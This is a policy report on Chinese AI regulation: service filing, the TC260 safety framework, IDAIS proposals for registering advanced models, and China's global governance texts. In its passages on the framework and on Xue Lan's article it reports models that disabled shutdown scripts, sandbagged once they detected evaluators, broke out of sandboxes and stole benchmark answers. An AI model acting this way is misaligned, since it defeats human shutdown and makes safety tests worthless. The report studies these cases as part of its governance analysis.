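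The tests do not measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, copy itself or deceive its operators. An answer with instructions for a weapon could count as a threat to national security or as "other content prohibited by laws", and the model would lose a mark. But the standard does not require a company to include a question that could prompt such an answer, or to find out how much the model knows.

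In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these risks. It left the passage out of the 2025 standard and now deals with catastrophic risks in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework.

Pi and colleagues describe large-model filing as a review of a model's latent technical capability and structural risk. That description fits some of the standard's requirements, such as regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but not the output tests. Chinese officials have gained a lot of practice in judging what a model will say, but these tests give them very little practice in judging what a skilled attacker could do with it.

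### Foreign models and open weights

Foreign developers must also file. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows the CAC to have other agencies block it.

The TC260 document of 2024 allowed a provider to build on another company's foundation model only if that model was on file, which ruled out unfiled foreign models, including those from American laboratories. The 2025 standard omits this clause, but the lighter registration route still requires a filed model, so a product built on an unfiled one would presumably have to go through the full procedure.

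Apple's solution was to use Chinese models. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published the filing of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI functions, under the name of an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai (可, 2026, *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重*). Samsung and five Chinese phone makers completed filings for their own on-device services at the same time.

Alibaba told the newspaper that its Qwen model would handle text, images and content generation for Apple's Chinese users, and an unnamed source said Baidu would work on search and the Siri assistant. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had said in February 2025 that Apple needed a local partner for its phones' AI services in China.

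Apple's filing number seems to contain the date 16 June 2025. If that is when the application began, it took thirteen months, far longer than the two-month average in Beijing.

Even after approval, Apple had still not introduced the service in mainland China by October, almost two years after its original release, Tate (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. In November, Apple completed another filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Filing therefore depends on both the model behind a service and the setting in which people use it.

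The standard has special rules for models that run on a phone or computer. The device must screen the model's output with a keyword list, update that list whenever it is online, and keep safety logs. The provider thus remains responsible for a model that runs on someone else's hardware.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into this system because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard sets a separate filing duty for such a release. The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." This definition clearly covers a company that downloads the weights and opens a chatbot to the mainland public. It doesn't clearly cover a developer that only uploads the weights, although officials could interpret the "etc." to include one.

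The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, also run public services, so they have to file anyway. But the filing covers only the service they operate, not copies of the model run by other users, who can remove the keyword filter or retrain the model. An international register of dangerous models would probably include the release of the weights itself, which China's filing rules do not clearly require developers to report.

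### The amended Cybersecurity Law

Most of China's specific duties for AI companies come from ministerial rules. The Cybersecurity Law, a statute, has also covered AI since amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the amendments as adding dedicated AI provisions and extending the law's reach beyond China's borders.

The new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a licence for AI models or a new duty to file them, but the CAC can now cite a statute when it expands its supervision.

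The law's wider reach gives Chinese authorities more power over foreign organisations and individuals who endanger China's cybersecurity. It does not give foreign bodies any power over Chinese developers.

### Enforcement

Officials rarely need to punish a company that wants to launch lawfully, because they can keep it waiting. Formal enforcement falls mainly on companies that skip the procedure. The largest known action after the removal of ChatGPT apps from an app store in July 2023 was a 2025 CAC campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included unfiled and unregistered services, as well as products for purposes such as digitally undressing people in photographs. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents.

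Pi and colleagues also cite a People's Daily report from November 2025 about action against a group of apps that broke the rules on labelling AI-generated content. They add that, in extreme cases, individuals responsible for a failure to file can face criminal liability. None of these actions was based on how capable a model was.

### The five questions for large-model filing

A company that offers a service to the public must report it to its local CAC office, even if another company developed the model. The central CAC then completes the filing. If an application only calls a model that has already been filed, reporting to the local office is enough.

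The filing duty arises when a company prepares to offer a service that could influence or mobilise the public in mainland China, not when it trains a more capable model.

The company tests its own model first, and then officials or their contractors question the model through an account. This is a more serious check than the algorithm registry because the reviewers see the model's behaviour for themselves. However, they see it much as a customer would, and the procedure does not let foreign or international evaluators repeat the test.

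A company that doesn't satisfy the officials has to revise its model before it can launch. If it launches anyway, it risks being removed from the app stores and having to shut the service down.

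## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary guidance from TC260 that covers the extreme dangers the filing tests leave out. It pairs risks with technical countermeasures and recommends actions for officials, developers and users. TC260 has released a new version every September since 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week.

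The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0, and its data and technology support centre took part, according to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Industry contributes too. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, alongside leading research laboratories and the technical bodies closest to the government.

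TC260 presents the series as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals the Chinese government announced in 2023. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives this as its purpose, along with building consensus among governments and international organisations. All three versions include an English text. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, refers readers to the translation at the back of the Chinese document. SESEC had earlier described version 1.0 as a neutral toolbox that other countries could adapt.

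### How the three versions differ

Version 1.0 divided risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as a model's invented facts or poisoned training data, come from the technology itself, and application risks come from how people use it. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Version 3.0 keeps all three classes but focuses much more on agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, summarises the sequence this way in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

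| | Version 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Version 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Version 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three |
| Grading of risks | No three-factor scheme | By use, level of intelligence and scale | By the same factors |
| Loss of control | A possibility for the future | First among the principles for trustworthy AI, with emergency switches as a remedy | One of five governing principles, with reported cases |
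| Open-source models | Little discussion | Defects spread to later products, and criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Agents | No class of their own | No class of their own | A separate class and an appendix on managing them |

Version 1.0 already included loss of control, mentioning the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, considered the treatment of such risks substantial. But the passage in version 1.0 described a distant prospect and gave developers little guidance.

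Version 2.0 was more practical. TC260 recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warned that extremist groups could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and advised developers to keep such sensitive material out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

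The remedies for open-source models were weaker. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but found its proposed countermeasure unsatisfying, since it amounted to assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 apparently goes further. In a state television interview with Wen, republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said this version prohibits certain acts by people who download and use open-source models.

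TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes four kinds of failure in AI agents. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its task or drift from it. The tools it calls may feed it corrupted data. Its memory, which lets it carry information from one task to the next, may leak or become polluted. The framework has a separate list for robots and other AI with a physical body, which includes injuries to people and failures that spread through a group of machines.

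### Grading by use, intelligence and scale

Since version 2.0, TC260 has proposed grading risks by the use scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Regulators and companies are then supposed to match their precautions to the grade, and Wen explains that a company can relax its precautions when the risk is lower.

Suppose a hospital group uses the same model in three ways. This example assumes that "level of intelligence" includes how independently a system acts.

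| Use of the model | Use scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions about holiday rules | Mistakes cause little harm | Only answers questions | One hospital | Low |
| Drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve | Mistakes can injure patients | Plans a task, but a person decides | One hospital | Higher |
| Issues prescriptions by itself | Mistakes can injure patients | Acts without approval | 400 hospitals | Highest |

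The model is the same in every row, so the grade depends on how it is used. The second and third rows describe the same scenario, but the risk is higher in the third because no doctor checks the prescriptions and a single fault could affect patients in hundreds of places.

The scheme is closer than the filing rules to what an international register of advanced models would need, because it takes the system's abilities into account. But if a developer's fifty researchers use an unreleased model to help train its successor, the level of intelligence is very high while the number of users is tiny. The three factors alone don't determine which of these should count for more, and no hospital or banking regulator is responsible for the case.

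Sheehan and Singer found the scheme in version 2.0 rather general and a bit bureaucratic. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it to their field. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 also invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the scheme.

### Self-improvement, deception and shutdown

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 states that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can predict and control.

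A box in the chapter on inherent risks describes three kinds of behaviour that TC260 takes from industry reports, without naming the models:

- After a user ordered a model to shut down, it changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
- A model noticed that evaluators were testing it, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what it had done to get a more favourable result.
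- To raise its test score, a model broke out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. Although TC260 doesn't make the connection, the second threat applies to China's own filing procedure, since a model that recognises the officials' test could behave well until it is on the market.

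One principle at the start of version 3.0 is to prevent loss of control. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Another principle adds threats to human survival and development to the risks that require prompt action.

The chapter's opening paragraph also commits its readers to actively researching "consensus guidelines" for catastrophic risks from AI, but the cautious Chinese wording doesn't specify who should agree on them or by when. The same paragraph describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority. In the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the warning about self-acceleration and argues that China and the United States should slow their race, but the principles in version 3.0 contain no such proposal.

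These passages are harder to interpret because "control" has a history in Chinese politics. Senior leaders have long demanded that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from the context that they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. The box on shutdown scripts, by contrast, clearly concerns a machine that ignores its own user. Sheehan and Singer think the two concerns overlap, because an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Communist Party's control. An official could therefore worry sincerely about runaway AI and still want no foreign body involved in preventing it.

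### Closed models and export controls

TC260 criticises both closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, and open ones. It says that the developer of a closed model designs the safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can't see and can hardly audit or verify, and that users can't adjust the mechanisms. With an open model, it says, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't update all the copies.

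The complaint about closed models could support outside auditing. If a model is a safety risk because only its developer can check it, letting independent evaluators examine it is an obvious remedy, whether the model is Chinese or American. The complaint also suits Chinese industry, whose best-known models are open. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. TC260 probably had foreign competitors in mind, at least in part, and the passage does not call for international audits.

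TC260 also includes an entry that is openly about foreign policy. Listed under risks to computing infrastructure, it describes countries using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct the global AI supply chain and cut off chips, software, tools and services. TC260 names no country, but the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese reader may not find it strange that the same chapter covers trade restrictions and models that deceive their evaluators.

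This breadth is awkward for international talks. A Chinese delegation that used the Framework as its list of AI risks could put chip controls on the agenda next to loss of control over AI, and Washington would be unlikely to accept chip controls as a safety problem. China has since adopted its own AI export controls, the subject of an October headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### What TC260 asks of other countries

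Version 3.0 addresses international governance mainly in the fourth of its five principles, which calls for more exchange across borders and disciplines, and for countries to coordinate their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The aim is to form a global governance framework with broad consensus soon. The fifth principle also calls for international consensus on preventing loss of control.

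A government could endorse these aims without changing anything it does. None of the five principles mentions an international register, a duty to report incidents abroad, or testing by foreign evaluators. They reach only the first of the five steps of oversight, common standards.

The fourth principle also names the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded two months before the release, as an example of the "authoritative, open" platforms that countries should make full use of. As a platform, WAICO would be a place to meet and coordinate, and the clause gives it no role in receiving reports or carrying out inspections. The clause doesn't name the United Nations, which the Foreign Ministry regularly calls the main channel for AI governance, but the words "such as" leave room for it.

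Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, had predicted this arrangement, in which the CAC would focus on its domestic system and maintain its influence through the yearly Framework, while the new world organisation would represent China and its partners abroad. If that is right, the officials with filing experience would have little part in designing an international register.

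Version 2.0 came slightly closer to the second step, reports by governments. Sheehan and Singer found that a few passages called for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats. But voluntary sharing is much less than a duty to report. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the document did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

The nearest thing to a register of advanced models was a domestic one proposed in version 1.0, an official Chinese document from 2024. TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability passed a certain threshold, as well as those used in particular industries. It gave no figure for the threshold. The filing rules do not include registration by capability.

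Chinese work on incidents has also remained domestic. In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they mention the most extreme risks only briefly. After the release of version 3.0, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry associations pass on news of incidents to security firms and companies that use AI, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). An international incident register could draw on such reports if the government allowed associations to share them abroad.

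### Expert opinion or state commitment

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as a record of how the Chinese state thinks through a new technology before deciding how to handle it. They compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn.

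Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it at a domestic event, a week before a UN General Assembly meeting at which China presented a different AI initiative, and the earlier version had mostly affected Chinese standards. However, the English translation and the link to the 2023 initiative suggest a foreign audience. Sheehan and Singer took their conclusion as a reason to trust the document, since officials have less cause to exaggerate their worries in instructions to their own bureaucracy than in a diplomatic text.

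Version 3.0 also came out at the domestic cybersecurity week, which supports that reading. But the Foreign Ministry cited it the next day, so diplomats now use it as well.

A sceptic can object, with good evidence, that a guidance document shows what Chinese experts think rather than what the state has committed to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion from May 2026, one speaker said the government had raised AI safety as a subject to consider but had not made up its mind.

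In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with stronger language, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) raises the same doubt about its status, noting that some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

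The objection is right that the Framework does not show commitment, but it is more than expert opinion. The country's main AI regulator guided all three versions, and the Framework was launched at the opening ceremony of a government event, which would be unusual for professors' personal views. The Framework shows that officials are willing to treat loss of control as a legitimate subject. Their compulsory rules are better evidence of whether they would accept a duty because of that risk.

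### Which risks have become tests

Officials have so far set requirements for the more familiar risks. The table compares some of the risks in the Framework with the standard for large-model filing and the rules on labelling and companion chatbots.

| Risk in the Framework | Requirement for companies |
|---|---|
| Illegal, false or discriminatory answers | Tests with minimum pass marks |
| Backdoors in a model | Regular checks |
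| AI-generated content that people mistake for real | Labels |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | A safety assessment for companion services |
| Knowledge that helps build weapons of mass destruction | No test of what the model knows |
| Deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown | No test |
| Recursive self-improvement | No test or report |

TC260 discussed emotional dependence on human-like AI (fourth row) in version 2.0, in September 2025, and the CAC and its partner agencies issued binding measures on companion services only seven months later. The concerns in the last three rows have not led to similar measures, although TC260 raised loss of control in 2024, a year before it wrote about emotional dependence in any depth.

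One explanation is that content has always been the core of China's binding AI rules, as Sheehan and Singer point out. They expected this to continue. Another is that the science isn't ready. Counting how many of 1,000 answers are unacceptable is fairly easy, but establishing that a model has no hidden abilities is much harder. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China was behind the United States in evaluating the most serious risks.

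In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its AI safety benchmark. It now covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The filing standard doesn't include these tests. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a later state-led project to build a benchmark for large models had more ordinary aims, such as preventing data leaks and false answers.

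After the release of version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told state media that China still lacked some basic checks. He said it needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

### The five questions for the Framework

The Framework does not require anyone to report anything, so it names no authority to receive reports. It provides a risk grade instead of a reporting trigger, and a regulator or company can use the grade to judge how much care a particular use deserves.

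The plan for checking is more definite. Li Yangchun described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, 央广网 reported. Li works at the China Academy of Cyberspace research institute, which helped draft version 3.0. Li didn't say who the third parties would be. Using foreign evaluators would depart considerably from current filing practice.

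The Framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. But Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, and the CAC, which guided the writing of the Framework, also decides which AI services may launch.

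## Chinese scientists' and jurists' proposals for registering advanced models

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have called for models to be registered based on how powerful they are, which the current filing rules don't require. They did so with foreign colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began near Oxford in October 2023. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and each produced a statement.

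### From Oxford to London

In the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments require registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Registration was meant to help governments see emerging risks they were missing. The signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of the most advanced developers.

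IDAIS's Beijing statement of March 2024, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, went further and called for immediate "domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, which a developer can estimate before knowing what the model will be able to do. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and help them stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.

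The signatories also proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these abilities. An international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met global standards, and access to world markets would depend on the result.

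IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, added a proposal for an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. These included model registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs that call for a response. The body could later set standards for verification.

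Under all three statements, developers would register with their own governments. The Venice body would check that a country had a register, but the signatories did not ask it to keep one itself. They came closest to international registration when they wrote that future research might one day let states verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs". A government could therefore accept much of the proposal without giving its developers' files to a foreign body, although the international audit would be harder to accept.

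Registration is less prominent in the later statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the Shanghai signatories of July 2025 called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that states could verify, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, but its summary does not mention registration.

In the London statement of April 2026, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay, with a "legal compact" to make this binding. They asked for neither a register nor a new international body, and left the evaluations to each leading jurisdiction's "domestic capacity". The official Chinese translation renders this as *zizhu*, a word that also suggests self-reliance. Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院,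 published the statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

### Who signed

These are some of the main Chinese signatories of the three statements that asked for registration:

| Signatory | Position | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University, Turing Award winner | All three |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of the UN's advisory body on AI | All three |
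| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | All three |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Oxford and Beijing; published lists disagree on Venice |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance | Beijing, Venice |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing |
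| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu | Venice |

The industry signatories are notable because Zhipu and ByteDance might have to register their training runs under such a scheme, though a head of research's signature doesn't commit the company.

### How this differs from filing

The five questions bring out the contrast with China's filing of generative AI services.

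| Question | Chinese filing | Registration in the first three IDAIS statements |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Companies offering a service to the public | Those who create, sell or use a powerful model (Oxford) |
| To whom? | The CAC | Their own government |
| What triggers the duty? | A public service that could influence or mobilise opinion | High capability (Oxford); high compute or capability, including in training (Beijing) |
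| Who checks? | The CAC and its contractors | National regulators and independent auditors, with an international audit of each country's rules (Beijing) |
| What follows from failure? | The service can't launch, or app stores remove it | Governments could stop dangerous models; countries with inadequate rules could lose market access |

None of the statements specifies a numerical threshold. Wherever governments set it, the two systems would cover quite different models, as these invented cases show.

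| Case | Chinese filing | Registration by capability or compute |
|---|---|---|
| A small company offers the public a weak chatbot built on its own model | Yes | No |
| A laboratory trains an extremely powerful model and uses it only for its own research | No | Yes |
| A developer uploads the weights of such a model but runs no service | Unclear | Yes |
| A large company offers such a model to the public | Yes | Yes |

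Even in the last case, officials would need information that the filing tests don't collect, such as how much compute was used to train the model and whether it could help with a biological weapon or evade its operators. The CAC could reuse its online system and company records, but it would need new tests and probably different staff.

Read literally, the Oxford statement would require anyone who used a copy of a sufficiently powerful open model to register it. Wang Junsheng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), wrote in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily in July 2026 that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times. Most of those copies would presumably fall below the threshold, but registering every copy of even one popular frontier model would be nearly impossible. The Beijing signatories did not repeat the demand to register copies.

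### Licences in the scholars' draft laws

Chinese jurists have approached the problem through domestic law. The model AI law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), first published in 2023, would have a national AI authority keep a "negative list" of products and services that could do serious harm, for instance to national security or the public interest. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a licence first. Other AI products and services would need only a filing.

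Because the licence covers development, it could apply to a model that is never released to the public. It would also be a formal licence, which a statute can create but the CAC's own rules cannot.

A second group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published *人工智能法（学者建议稿）*, a scholars' proposal for an AI law, in March 2024. The proposal places stricter duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a level of computing power, parameters or use that the authorities would set. This threshold is closer to the IDAIS trigger than the negative list is, though it also depends on how widely people use a model. Both drafts give supervisory powers to Chinese authorities.

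Neither draft has legal force, and the government has moved slowly on a law of its own. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan referred only to legislative work for the healthy development of AI. On 3 November 2026 the national economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

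"AI legislation" could mean one comprehensive law or several narrower ones. The promised life-cycle standards may matter more for registration, because a model's life cycle begins well before launch. Standards for training could give officials a reason to ask about models that the current filing rules miss. But a developer can follow a standard without reporting anything, so a register would still need a separate rule that requires reporting.

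### Development, sovereignty and the United Nations

Other Chinese experts start from the unequal distribution of AI. Liao Fan, director of the CASS Institute of World Economics and Politics, published *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* in Guangming Daily on 9 September 2026. Liao begins with rich countries' control of algorithms, computing power and data, then criticises "Cold War thinking" that splits the world into technological blocs, and turns to safety third. He separates failures inside AI systems, such as invented facts and software flaws, from misuse by terrorists and criminals who gain access to open models or commercial programming interfaces.

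An English summary, ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), reports that Liao favours regulation centred on the UN and suggests exploring mechanisms, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. These could involve governments reporting to each other, but that is very different from registering training runs. The headline says Beijing is "demanding" UN controls, which overstates one scholar's suggestion.

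Liao also warns governments against defining national security so broadly that it restricts other countries' right to develop. Someone who holds that view might well object to the market-access penalty in the Beijing statement. Under this penalty, companies from a country that failed the audit could lose market access, and poorer countries with few regulators would be most likely to fail.

The Beijing signatories cited the Cold War as proof that rivals can cooperate to avert a catastrophe, but the nuclear comparison also has Chinese critics. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued that such comparisons don't account for how differently AI and nuclear technology work and spread. They also argued that a Cold War frame reduces the problem to China and the United States and leaves out everyone else. Their argument counts against copying nuclear institutions,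 but a register based on compute doesn't depend on the analogy.

Wang Junsheng, who accuses some Western companies of "digital colonialism", wants the UN to have the core role. Wang also presents China's 2023 generative AI measures as a reference for other countries, especially developing ones. Countries that copied the measures could each run their own filing system without reporting to anyone abroad.

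Putting the UN first may also mean waiting. *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a paper from Fudan University, describes the UN as the institution with the greatest potential to connect scattered efforts. Yet the November essay in *Qiushi* acknowledges that the UN framework struggles to coordinate them. It criticizes countries' lack of common rules for when and how to report flaws in AI models, and says this delayed the response when defects in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. A shared incident register would address that criticism more directly than a register of models.

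Xue Lan belongs to both groups. In October 2026, two years after signing the Venice statement, Xue set out priorities for international institutions in Guangming Daily. Xue writes frankly about the danger, opening with a frontier model that broke into an open-source platform's servers in July and stole the answers to a benchmark. But the article doesn't mention registration. Xue asks for mutual recognition of safety evaluations, under which countries would accept each other's test results, and for help with open models, and would leave highly sensitive issues to talks between the major powers or small groups of states.

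Xue's priorities may have changed, or he may have chosen what seemed achievable for readers of a Party newspaper. Mutual recognition of tests would still be a real step, since a Chinese regulator would have to trust a foreign test. It would also leave each government in charge of testing its own companies.

### How close the proposals are to state policy

The Chinese signatories are well connected. Xue has chaired an expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry, and Fu was a career diplomat. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. Participants met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. The government evidently tolerates this work and wants to hear about it, though the account of the officials' reaction comes from the organisers.

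Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found IDAIS, said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations. He was quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement of the Venice statement, and gave no examples of such policies or regulations.

One official text may reflect the scientists' influence. In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 proposed a threshold-based register six months after the Beijing signatories had asked for almost the same thing. TC260 didn't credit them, and it could have taken the idea from elsewhere, since compute thresholds were already common in policy debates abroad. It also left out the international audit they had proposed, and more than two years later, officials still have not made registration mandatory.

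None of the Chinese signatories of the first three statements was listed with a post in a ministry or regulator. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the Shanghai statement. One was Wei Kai, the director of its AI institute. So the signatories closest to the state joined after the demand for registration had faded, and the statement they signed was about evaluations and red lines.

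Concern about extreme risks has also reached China's leaders by other routes. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. Xi Jinping has since mentioned loss of control in a public speech, but DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the scientists' specific worry that a model may pursue goals its makers never intended.

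A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, notes that IDAIS and similar meetings have already discussed many of the technical questions and describes the remaining obstacles as more political than technical. It recommends that China and the United States begin with misuse, for example through a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities. This suggests that not all experts who know the IDAIS proposals well would have governments start with a register of advanced models.

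## China's official proposals for global AI rules

The Chinese government has also proposed global AI rules, but in much vaguer terms than the scientists did. The Foreign Ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, and the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. China (2025) sent both texts to a UN commission on science and technology that November. Xi Jinping opened the next conference on 17 July 2026 with a speech, published in English as *Full text* (2026). Five days later the Foreign Ministry released *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026).

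None of the four proposals is binding, and none mentions registering AI models with an international body. They include measures drawn from China's domestic practice but usually don't specify who would carry them out.

| Text | What resembles domestic practice | Who would carry it out | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative (2023) | Testing by risk level, graded management, AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Developers, for explainability and data quality; otherwise an unspecified "we" | Suppliers should respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they serve |
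| Action Plan (2025) | Graded management, a risk testing system, traceability for AI services, safer training data | International standards bodies, for technical standards; otherwise all parties | A guiding principle, and a condition for global digital governance |
| Xi's speech (2026) | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response | An unspecified "we" | Xi doesn't use the word, but opposes placing one country's security above others' |
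| Position paper (2026) | Global standards and a system for testing and assessing the risk levels of large models | "Countries" | Each country may choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products |

The Initiative appeared three months after the Interim Measures on generative AI, and its clauses on grading and testing resemble the CAC's filing requirements for chatbots. But no clause requires developers to submit documents to anyone before a launch.

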